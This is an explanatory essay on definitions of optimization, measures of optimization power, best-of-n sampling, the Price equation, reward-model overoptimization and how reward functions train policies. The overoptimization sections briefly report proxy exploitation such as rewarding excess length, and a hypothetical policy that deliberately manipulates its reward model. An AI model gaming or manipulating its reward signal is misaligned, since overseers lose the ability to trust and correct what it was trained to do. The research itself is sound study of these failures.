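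The robot also adds a weakness, because a tiny change to its code could disable it. A different tiny change, such as reversing one sign, could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change gives it a new target and leaves it just as robust. A thermostat is retargetable because turning the dial changes its target temperature. The valley isn't, because moving its lowest point means moving a lot of earth, and neither is a planet with self-reinforcing snow cover. Retargetability is a more careful version of the idea that a real optimizer has a standard someone could change without changing the machinery. Flint treats it as a matter of degree rather than a requirement for being an optimizer.

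Some familiar systems fail the definition. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are in motion, all the balls come to rest in different places. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. (The essay later cites a satellite as a system that settles into a repeating cycle, which seems to be a slip, since nothing draws the satellite back to its old orbit.) The water in a capped bottle stays where it is, but if a molecule gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

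Flint also rejects the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for that person's income, since a person without a liver would earn little. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that looking for the responsible organ is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Similarly, he says natural selection may explain where a tree's seed came from, but it doesn't drive that particular tree to grow back after someone cuts it down.

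### Objections to Flint's definition

Flint says his concept is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor, and a reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought the two were the same. On this view, the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that moves to the target from everywhere in the basin will also do so after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. That seems right for a single disturbance, but the clause still has some use, because an observer can find out where the basin ends by disturbing the system.

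The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches its resting point only in a particular valley. Grouping all attractors together also puts bacteria spreading infection and a planet warming out of control in the same category as capable AI systems, although the remedies have little in common. This is a fair criticism of the definition as a guide to danger, but it may be less damaging to the definition as an account of optimization, since Flint already treats agents as a narrower class.

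The word "small" is also unclear. A reader asked whether a system still qualifies if its target set has just one state fewer than the basin. A ratio of sizes would answer that, but it requires a way to measure size, which is hard to do for physical systems. Flint argues that the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system, because the disordered states it is heading for make up nearly all possible states. Another reader applied the same way of counting to a mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed box of soil. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, rises as the mushroom grows, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms at the end than at the beginning, and the mushroom doesn't qualify as an optimizing system either.

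The ball's target is small only if we track the ball's position and ignore the motion of the molecules. If we count every atom, the target is not small, because the ball's energy ends up as heat in the ground. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, or judging a system only up to some chosen time. These suggestions help with the objection that everything eventually decays, but they leave open which variables to count. His definition therefore needs a choice much like Yudkowsky's choice of measure.

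A fixed target set also doesn't suit open-ended goals. Flint notes that a person who wants money has no final bank balance to reach. Readers proposed replacing the set with an ordering of states and asking whether the system reliably moves up it. Flint was wary because some ordering fits whatever a system does, so every system would qualify. The feedback definition is less vulnerable to this objection because it counts only an ordering that the signal imposes.

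Flint's definition requires a system to start outside the target and move into it. The objection I find hardest to answer is that a program can minimize a function without ever holding a poor answer that it goes on to improve. It calculates the slope as a formula and solves for the point where the slope is zero. A defender can say that any running computer passes through a series of physical states, so there is still a path into the target. But the definition also requires the system to correct for disturbances along the way, and this program doesn't. To minimize (*x* − 7)², it writes the slope as 2*x* − 14, sets it to zero and gets 7. If someone changes the 14 to a 10 before the program solves the equation, it returns 5, and no later step corrects the error. By Flint's test it is therefore just a fragile program, although by the textbook definition it is an optimization algorithm.

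### Demski: selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in 2019 because he thought people were using "optimizer" for two kinds of thing, which differ first in how they can try options. A selection process can produce any option and get direct feedback on it. Trying one option doesn't affect how good another is, and only the final output matters. The simplest case is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects the rest in a single pass.

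A control process has none of these freedoms. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows one path. Its sensors provide partial information along the way, but the full result is available only when it's too late to change course. Each turn also changes which turns are possible next.

One kind of process often contains the other. A chess program in a real game is a control process, since it can't take back a move. To choose each move, it examines many continuations on an imaginary board and discards most of them, which is selection. Demski judges the search by whether it finds the best move according to the program's model of the game, and the player by whether it wins. A program with a poor model can find that move and still lose, which is why he compares the distinction to the one between a map and its territory.

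Selection can also produce or contain a controller. Engineers may train a network to control a robot by trying out many settings in a simulator. A search algorithm also has to choose which candidate to evaluate next, which is a small control problem because the computing time spent on each evaluation can't be recovered. Some algorithms build a model of how the scores vary, and could in principle run a second search inside that model.

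Demski looked for a sharp criterion to distinguish selection from control and didn't find one that satisfied him. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, because the common training methods are selection with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He then considered whether earlier choices affect later ones, but a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts is a counterexample. Pulling one lever doesn't change what the others pay, but the gambler keeps every win and loss, so each pull matters and the problem is one of control. His best candidate was whether only the end result matters or every result along the way does. This criterion fails for evolution, which he considers selection but which has no final result.

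Some readers thought evolution was the wrong example of selection because it can't return to an earlier stage, can't reach most possible organisms, and operates in the world rather than on a model of it. By Demski's list of features, it looks more like control. Another reader objected to any suggestion that control is just a fallback for when search takes too many resources, arguing that search is needed only when the answer isn't yet known. To heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, for example, nobody needs to compare heating schedules, because leaving the heater on until the water is warm is already optimal.

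### Inner search or outward behaviour

Demski noticed that his definition of selection specifies much of what happens inside a system, such as generating and evaluating options, while his definition of control mainly describes how well a system performs, as seen from the outside. He wondered whether selection and control were two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

One reader of the post argued that the deeper divide is between searching internally and behaving as though something were being optimized. This reader used Flint's definition for the behaviour and proposed that everything with an internal search also satisfies it, because the search moves the program's own memory towards a good answer. The converse is false, since a tree satisfies the definition by regrowing but does not compare possible trees.

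Another reader identified a weak point in the proposal: a search happens inside a model of the world, and the model can be wrong. A navigation program with an old map may find the shortest route but send the driver to a bridge that no longer exists. The program's memory has then reached its target, although the car hasn't. Whether this is an optimizing system in Flint's sense depends on whether the system is taken to be the computer or the whole journey. The one-shot solver is also a difficult case here, because it finds the best answer internally without moving towards it in stages.

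The divide matters for trained networks because one influential definition of a learned optimizer requires an internal search and ignores behaviour. Demski didn't call that choice wrong, but he thought things start to seem like agents before they contain a search. A review of *Selection vs Control* points out that a machine built on one plan can imitate a machine built on another, so knowing a machine's inner structure may tell us less about its behaviour than we would hope.

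### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. Demski classified the thermostat and Flint classified the ball, but most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Feedback definition | Yudkowsky | Flint | Demski |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, but weakly | Yes | Control |
| Ball in a valley | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but weakly | Neither |
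| Snow feedback | Yes | Hardly | Yes, with two targets | Neither |
| Guess-and-check | Yes, if it keeps a running best | Yes | Yes, while it keeps guessing | Selection |
| One-shot solver | No | Yes | No | Control, if either |

A thermostat satisfies Yudkowsky's rule. In a house where people open doors at odd times, nobody can predict when the heater will next come on, but it's easy to predict that the room will be near 20 degrees. The thermostat is a weak case, though, because its mechanism is so simple that describing it works about as well as naming the target.

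A ball rolling into a valley meets the feedback definition, as does a cooling cup of coffee. The slope under the ball acts as the signal, and it pushes the ball to a new place with a new slope, which completes the loop. The ball also fits Flint's definition, because there is a basin and a target. Yudkowsky's viewpoint adds little, because "it rolls downhill" already predicts the result. Demski's categories cover processes that try out options and processes that sense and act, and the ball does neither. He says bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators, which is also true of the ball.

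A planet in balance at 40 per cent snow cover becomes fully covered in the ninth decade if it starts at 42 per cent, and bare in the eighth if it starts at 38 per cent. For Flint, the covered and bare states together form a small target set, and each is stable, since a covered planet that loses a tenth of its snow soon regains it. Assuming that the planet prefers snow correctly predicts only the first result, while the physics of reflected heat predicts both. On the outcome view, the planet therefore barely counts as an optimizer, although its signal and dynamics are clear.

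The feedback definition is the only one whose result depends on how the guess-and-check program keeps track of its guesses. Yudkowsky's definition uses only the final answer and its rank. Flint's tests whether the program recovers from a disturbance, and both versions do. If someone overwrites the best guess with 15 during a run, 15 of the 21 possible numbers would improve on it. If the program keeps a list instead, erasing a good entry does no lasting harm as long as the guessing continues. Demski's definition classes both versions as selection because they try options before anyone uses one.

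**One-shot solver.** Like guess-and-check, the solver is an optimizer under Yudkowsky's definition because its answer is the best of the available numbers, and predicting that it will return the minimum is easier than doing the algebra. It doesn't meet the feedback definition, because it has no candidate whose result affects the next step, or Flint's, because it doesn't recover from a disturbance. Demski says that as the difficulty of evaluating an option rises without limit, a search turns into pure control, because the process has to commit to one option without testing any. The process may still know something about the objective, such as its source code, and he treats that knowledge as equivalent to sensors. A program that reads a formula and returns one answer fits this description, so it belongs in the same class as the missile.

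## Measuring how much a signal has selected

A ranking of states is enough to tell which way a process is moving, because we can check whether each new state ranks above the last. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page that defines optimization using such rankings, notes that it's harder to tell which of two processes optimizes more strongly. Comparing their strength usually requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

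Suppose the hill-climbing program, whose best value was 7, moves from 2 to 5 in one run and from 6 to 7 in another. Both runs move up the ranking, but the ranking doesn't show which went further. The first run gains 3 and the second gains only 1, but the second reaches the best value.

### Optimization power in bits

Counting the alternatives gives an answer. In bits, Yudkowsky's measure is:

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes that rank at least as high)

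Each extra bit halves the share. If the possible results are the whole numbers from 0 to 20, and all count equally, the scores are:

| Result | Numbers at least as good | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 of 21 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 5 of 21 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 3 of 21 | 2.81 |
| 7 | 1 of 21 | 4.39 |

Moving from 2 to 5 adds 1.14 bits and moving from 6 to 7 adds 1.58, so the last step adds more than the three earlier steps combined.

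These figures depend on the list of alternatives. If the list ran from 0 to 2,000, a result of 7 would score almost 11 bits, even if the program took the same steps. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the measure is loosely defined. A one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits, but it isn't clear what "a million random tries" means.

Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A score of 2 bits means the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. One reader gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default chance is 1/2 in Berkeley and 1/1,024 in the desert, getting the taco scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 bits in the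 desert. Those scores seem right, but the reader thought that finding the correct default distribution was the whole problem, because that distribution already contains most of the answer to how hard the task is.

Another reader worried that nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so for that person nothing would count as an optimizer. A defender of the measure replied that the baseline leaves the optimizer out, so learning that an optimizer is present doesn't change the score.

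The choice of ranking matters just as much. A result of 7 scores 4.39 bits if 7 is best, but 0.58 bits if larger numbers are better. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined someone whose brain gives off a photon of waste heat as they flick a switch to save the universe. A mind that cared only about photons might see this person as a photon maximizer who hit the switch by accident.

The number of bits doesn't measure effort or difficulty either. One comment describes an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then searches the universe to confirm it is gone. Another comment compares two ways to fill a file with ten million binary digits. Making all the digits the same scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two files qualify. Making the file play as a pleasant song scores less,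 because far more files qualify, yet most people would find it much harder. Yudkowsky again replied that difficulty depends on the searcher, since one that guessed at random would find the first task harder.

### Attempts to repair the measure

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it's almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities. These have no natural zero or unit, so 0, 5 and 10 can describe the same preferences as 100, 150 and 200. The post therefore measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one.

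The formula fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to the total, so the other two contribute all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits no matter how good it is.

The post itself rejects the formula because an outcome that can't happen affects the score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10. The best contributes 10 of the 15 units and scores 0.58 bits. Now add an outcome with utility −990 and probability zero. The three possible outcomes are then 990, 995 and 1,000 above the worst, so the best contributes 1,000 of 2,985 units and scores 1.58 bits. The defect is serious whether the score rises or falls. According to the post, such additions can make the score arbitrarily low, but in this calculation it rises towards the plain ranking measure.

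The post also considers an approach by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into probabilities so that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome. However, the number of bits saved then equals the gain in expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits even though the agent behaves the same way.

Scott Garrabrant has suggested scoring the change in probabilities instead. His measure is the size of the smallest shift away from the default distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. Changing units doesn't affect the score, but the measure applies to whole distributions and no longer scores individual outcomes. It also requires a way to measure how far apart two distributions are.

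### Best-of-n sampling

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each possible output's new probability to its old one, weighting each output by its new probability. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The simplest process to measure this way is best-of-*n* sampling, which is guess-and-check with *n* outputs drawn from a language model. Its divergence from the original model follows in a few steps:

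1. Give each output a rank *t* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, every rank is equally likely, so the density is 1.
2. The best of *n* draws ranks below *t* only if all of them do, which has probability *t*ⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore *n* *t*ⁿ⁻¹.
3. The ratio of new to old density is *n* *t*ⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *t*.
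4. Averaged over winners, ln *t* is −1/*n*. The divergence is therefore ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The last column of the table gives the chance, *n*/(*n* + 1), that the winner scores higher than one fresh draw.

| *n* | Nats | Bits | Chance of beating a fresh draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 67% |
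| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky's measure gives different numbers from the divergence because it describes how surprising an outcome is, not how much the procedure changed the probabilities. The winner of 16 draws scores about 4.9 bits on average. Even a single random draw averages 1.44 bits, because some draws are good by luck, although the divergence is exactly zero when there is no selection.

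The derivation assumes independent draws, no ties in the scores and a model that almost never produces the same output twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 draws and grows without limit as *n* increases.

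For long pieces of text, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error with *n* draws is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With 16 draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

The divergence measures how much a signal has selected but not whether the signal was worth following, because the scores don't appear in the formula. A program that keeps the answer whose letters add up to the largest number moves just as far from the original model as one that keeps the most accurate answer, as long as ties are rare.

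### The Price equation

Natural selection also changes probabilities, which biologists call shares of a population. Suppose two types each make up half of a population, and their fitness, the average number of offspring per individual, is 1.2 and 1.0. Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness of 1.1, so the fitter type rises to 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1 = 0.545 and the other falls to 0.455. After ten generations, the fitter type's share is 0.86. One generation moves the population only 0.004 nats from where it started, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two draws.

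George Price published a more general equation in 1970. It covers any measurable trait:

mean fitness × change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change from parent to offspring)

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the example, if the trait is 1 for the fitter type and 0 for the other, the covariance is 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives a change of 0.045, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.545.

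The last term covers imperfect copying. If a tenth of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type, the term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06. This outweighs the covariance, so the fitter type's share falls to 0.491 even though selection favoured it.

The updating rule in the two-jar example is the same as the rule for the two types, with prediction in place of fitness. In 2025 the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank used the Price equation to put natural selection, Bayesian updating and common training algorithms for neural networks into one form. In this form, the change in the parameters is a force, which comes from the relationship between parameters and performance, multiplied by a scaling factor, plus terms for bias and noise. In the earlier gradient descent example, the force was 10 and the scaling factor was 0.1, so the first step was 1.

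This kind of unification explains why covariances and KL divergences keep turning up in fields that developed separately, and a result proved for one process may carry over to another. But the Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, whatever caused the change. If a population has five brown rabbits and five white ones, and a flood happens to drown three of the white ones, the share of brown rabbits rises from 0.5 to 0.71. In the equation, the whole rise appears as covariance between colour and survival, although colour had no effect on which rabbits drowned. The feedback definition requires the signal to cause the change, and establishing that takes an experiment or a causal model. The equation also takes fitness as given, so it can't be used to determine why one type does better, or whether a training process rewards what its designers wanted.

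### When the signal is imperfect

Language models are a good way to test what happens when selection gets stronger but the signal is slightly wrong. Developers often score outputs with a reward model, a network that estimates which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring the reward model's errors at scale would take an enormous number of human judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used 100,000 of this gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train and check proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

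At first both scores rose. With more selection, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with two curves:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early gains, and β determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy. For illustration, set α to 1 and β to 0.25 in the first curve:

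| *d* | Divergence in nats | Samples needed | Gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

With these values, drawing 22,000 samples gives the same result as drawing six. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the real curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at *n* = 60,000, which is about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

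Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same gains and the same later losses. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Training can change a policy in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without selecting for a better score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour greatly while adding little divergence. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike.

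Direct alignment methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence.

### Why the true score falls

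Random error in the signal can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow the same bell curve centred on zero. An answer with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 1.5, because on average half of the proxy score is noise. An answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. Stronger selection therefore still raises the expected gold score, though only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

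The gold score falls only if the relation between the two scores changes among extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to reward length, and strong selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to cause most of the decline. They also describe a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, but they thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

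The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment can't show how far human judgments differ from what people really want. It also used only one family of models and one set of tasks.

### How much data a signal needs

The 2022 study found that more comparisons make a proxy safer to select by, but it didn't find a clean rule for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with spread σ, a policy may diverge from the original by at most *K* nats, and *M* comparisons are available. If *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the original policy can't exceed

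σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The policy has no data on the rest, so at best it picks the top answer among those compared, and the maximum of a sample from a bell curve grows very slowly with the size of the sample. With σ and *p* both equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9. A million comparisons raise that limit by less than 40 per cent, to 5.4.

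Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed the square root of ln *M* with an *R*² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly, at 0.571, but growth in proportion to ln *M* reached 0.990, so that proxy's data aren't enough to tell the predicted curve from a slightly steeper one. For the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels, the predicted curve fitted better than all three alternatives they tried.

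The finding that gains from extra data diminish quickly therefore seems reliable, but the exact form of the relationship is less certain. The experiment also had no human judges, and instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, it reweighted a fixed set of answers by their proxy scores, much as fitness reweights the types in a population.

The theory explains the ceiling better than the fall. Its proof of what is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer the best possible estimate of its reward from the data. With such a proxy, a larger divergence budget never makes the result worse; the gain just stops growing. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from trained reward models falling short of this ideal. Aouad and colleagues cite research up to 2025, including a paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues, in which adjusting the scores pessimistically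 or using groups of reward models lessens the damage.

### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without estimation error. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) studies a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy correctly measures some of the things that matter and ignores others. Because resources are limited, raising one feature eventually means lowering another. Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, since any resources used for those features could go to the measured ones instead.

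Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and a state's true value is *x* + *y*. Limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that measures only happiness leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a clear loss from a start at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where the total is 4.

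Whether maximizing a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a mathematical condition called compactness. Neth considers it too weak, because it holds in this example even though someone who starts at (2, 2) gains, and too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy ignores starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) doesn't.

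Actual Balance seems plausible for many real proxies, such as a university department's count of publications, which ignores their significance. But the result concerns only the end point, not how soon the losses begin, and a process that stops early may never reach them. In the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, moderate selection was beneficial.

Neth considers several remedies. Using a set of proxies instead of one helps only if the set covers everything important, and some of what matters may be impossible to measure. His most modest suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to maximize the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement. It also requires someone to notice that the true value is falling while the measured value is still rising and, for an AI system, to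 be able to switch it off.

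## How a reward function serves as the signal

People use the word "reward" for three different things: a rule for assigning numbers, the number it gives on a particular occasion, and what the designer wanted to reward. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually learns, through training, to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone. Suppose its designer writes a rule that gives 1 when the sensor reads within a degree of 70 Fahrenheit and 0 otherwise. That rule is the reward function, and it covers every reading the sensor could give, including readings that never occur. The reward on a particular occasion is a number, such as the 1 the rule gives at noon when the sensor reads 69.5. If sunlight warmed the sensor to that reading while the room was really at 60, the number would still be 1, though the designer would have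 wanted a 0.

The finished thermostat's goal, if it has one, is separate from both the rule and the number. Its policy may be as simple as "heater on below 70", which doesn't involve reward. A more complex policy might have a goal, which could match the reward function, what the designer wanted, or neither.

This thermostat has two feedback loops. The fast one is the ordinary loop through the room. The slow one uses the reward to change the rule for running the heater, and only this loop needs a reward function.

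### Scores and corrections

Suppose a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54. If the teacher writes "56" in the margin, the feedback is instructive. It gives the correct answer, which would be the same whatever the pupil had written. If the teacher instead gives the answer 0 marks, the feedback is evaluative. The mark depends entirely on what the pupil wrote, and the pupil still doesn't know the correct answer.

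When developers train a language model with reward, the feedback is evaluative, meaning that the model writes an answer and gets a score for it. A score of 0.7 doesn't show whether a better answer exists, so the model can find one only by trying other answers. In the earlier stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, the feedback is instructive because the word that actually came next is the right answer.

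Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares reducing feedback to a score with judging a cake. The judge likes the shavings and the ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker can tell that this cake was better than one that scored 3, but not that it needed more cherries. The lab thinks the waste gets worse as tasks get longer. A research agent may work on one task for 5 to 30 minutes, and training then reduces everything that happened to a single number. Scoring each step wouldn't solve this, because a number still doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it.

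Reward can fairly be criticized for carrying little information, but that is also why it is so widely usable. Anyone who can tell a won chess game from a lost one can supply a reward without knowing which move was the mistake.

### Where the number enters

The number a reward function produces can have an effect in at least four places, each with different alternatives and a different loop.

The simplest use of a reward function is to rank finished outputs. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. The loop, if there is one, consists of the program updating its record of the best answer so far. The model's parameters don't change, so the next prompt goes to the same model. Developers can add a larger loop by training the model on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling. The training treats those answers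 as the right ones. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method with its reasoning model R1, building a set of about 800,000 samples near the end of one stage of reinforcement learning.

Reward can also weight a change to a policy's parameters. The policy takes an action, the reward function assigns a number, and a program uses that number to adjust the parameters so that the action becomes more or less likely. The adjusted policy then takes the next action. This process selects among possible actions, and indirectly among the parameter settings that make those actions likely. The network itself doesn't need access to the number.

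For language models, Lambert explains, a whole answer usually counts as one action and gets one score, although the model produces it in small pieces called tokens. If an answer of 500 tokens reaches the right result through one bad step, the bad step gets the same encouragement as the rest. The score is also not the whole signal. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximizes

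average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, a policy with an average reward of 1.0 and a divergence of 4 nats comes to 0.2. A policy with an average reward of 0.7 and a divergence of 1 nat comes to 0.5, so training favours it, even though the reward function alone would rank it lower.

A planner uses reward to score branches of a search. A well-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. From a given position, its network estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program simulates hundreds of continuations. It adds the outcome estimated from the last position of each continuation to the record of every move that led there. It then explores moves with a high average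 more often, with a bonus for promising moves that it has rarely examined.

Suppose move A starts with an estimate of 0.2 and move B with 0.5. The program looks further into B, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and gets an estimate of −0.9. B's average drops to −0.2, so the search turns to A (ignoring the bonus). The search is selecting among lines of play, and each new estimate affects later choices by changing the table of averages, while the parameters stay fixed.

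Most of the numbers in this search are predictions of reward, which researchers call values. The true reward, the result of the game, enters the search only when a continuation reaches the end. But the network learned these predictions from the results of finished games, so the reward function has shaped every number in the table.

Finally, a policy can receive reward as an input. For example, a user might give a language model's draft a score of 6 out of 10 and ask for a better one. The alternatives are the possible next drafts, and the feedback loop runs through the text of the conversation. This works only if the model already responds usefully to scores. A network that had never learned about scores might ignore the 6, but a parameter update would still change it.

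The feedback can also be richer than a number. Stanford AI Lab describes its method, Feedback Descent, in which an evaluator comments in words on each candidate and a language model reads the comments and writes a revision. The evaluator can be a program, a model or a person. The loop can run for up to 1,000 rounds without changing the model's parameters.

In one test, the lab searched for molecules that bind to a chosen protein. Two molecules had rewards of 5.037 and 4.236, which show only that the first was better overall. The detailed comments showed that the first bound less strongly because it lacked a chemical group called a basic amine, which suggested adding one. Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for molecules. However, the lab was testing its own method, and the method also drew on the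 language model's knowledge of chemistry, so the figure doesn't isolate how much information is lost by using a single number.

### The arithmetic of one update

The parameter route is the one that most people mean by reinforcement learning, and a choice between two levers is enough to show how it works. The policy stores one number for each lever, called a logit. Writing *L* and *R* for the two logits, the probability of pulling the left lever is

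*p* = exp(*L*) / (exp(*L*) + exp(*R*))

This formula is called the softmax. Equal logits give *p* = 0.5, and only the difference between them matters.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this type, changes each logit by the learning rate α, times the reward, times the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. For the left logit, with rewards *r*(left) and *r*(right), the steps are:

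1. If the policy pulls left, the logarithm is ln *p*, and its slope is 1 − *p*. The logit changes by α(1 − *p*) *r*(left).
2. If the policy pulls right, the logarithm is ln(1 − *p*), and its slope is −*p*. The logit changes by −α*p* *r*(right).
3. The policy pulls left with probability *p* and right with probability 1 − *p*. Weighting the two changes by these probabilities gives the expected change:

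α *p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*(left) − *r*(right))

The right logit always moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the rewards are 1 for left and 0 for right. The expected change is then 0.25α. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves it at 0.25α, because the difference is still 1. Single updates, however, become much more erratic:

| Rewards (left, right) | Change after pulling left | Change after pulling right | Average |
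| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | +0.5α | 0 | +0.25α |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5α | −5α | +0.25α |
| 11 and 10, minus 10.5 | +0.25α | +0.25α | +0.25α |

With a learning rate of 0.4 and rewards of 11 and 10, a single pull of the left lever raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, while a single pull of the right lever lowers it to 0.02. The policy therefore strongly favors whichever lever it tried first, although the rewards differ by only 1. If it tried the right lever first, it will then try the left one about once in 56 pulls, and each further pull of the right lever makes the left one slightly less likely.

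The usual remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average reward so far. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action doesn't affect the expected change. With a baseline of 10.5, pulling either lever raises *p* to 0.55. The right lever's reward of 10 is half a point below the baseline, so pulling it makes the right lever less likely to be chosen again.

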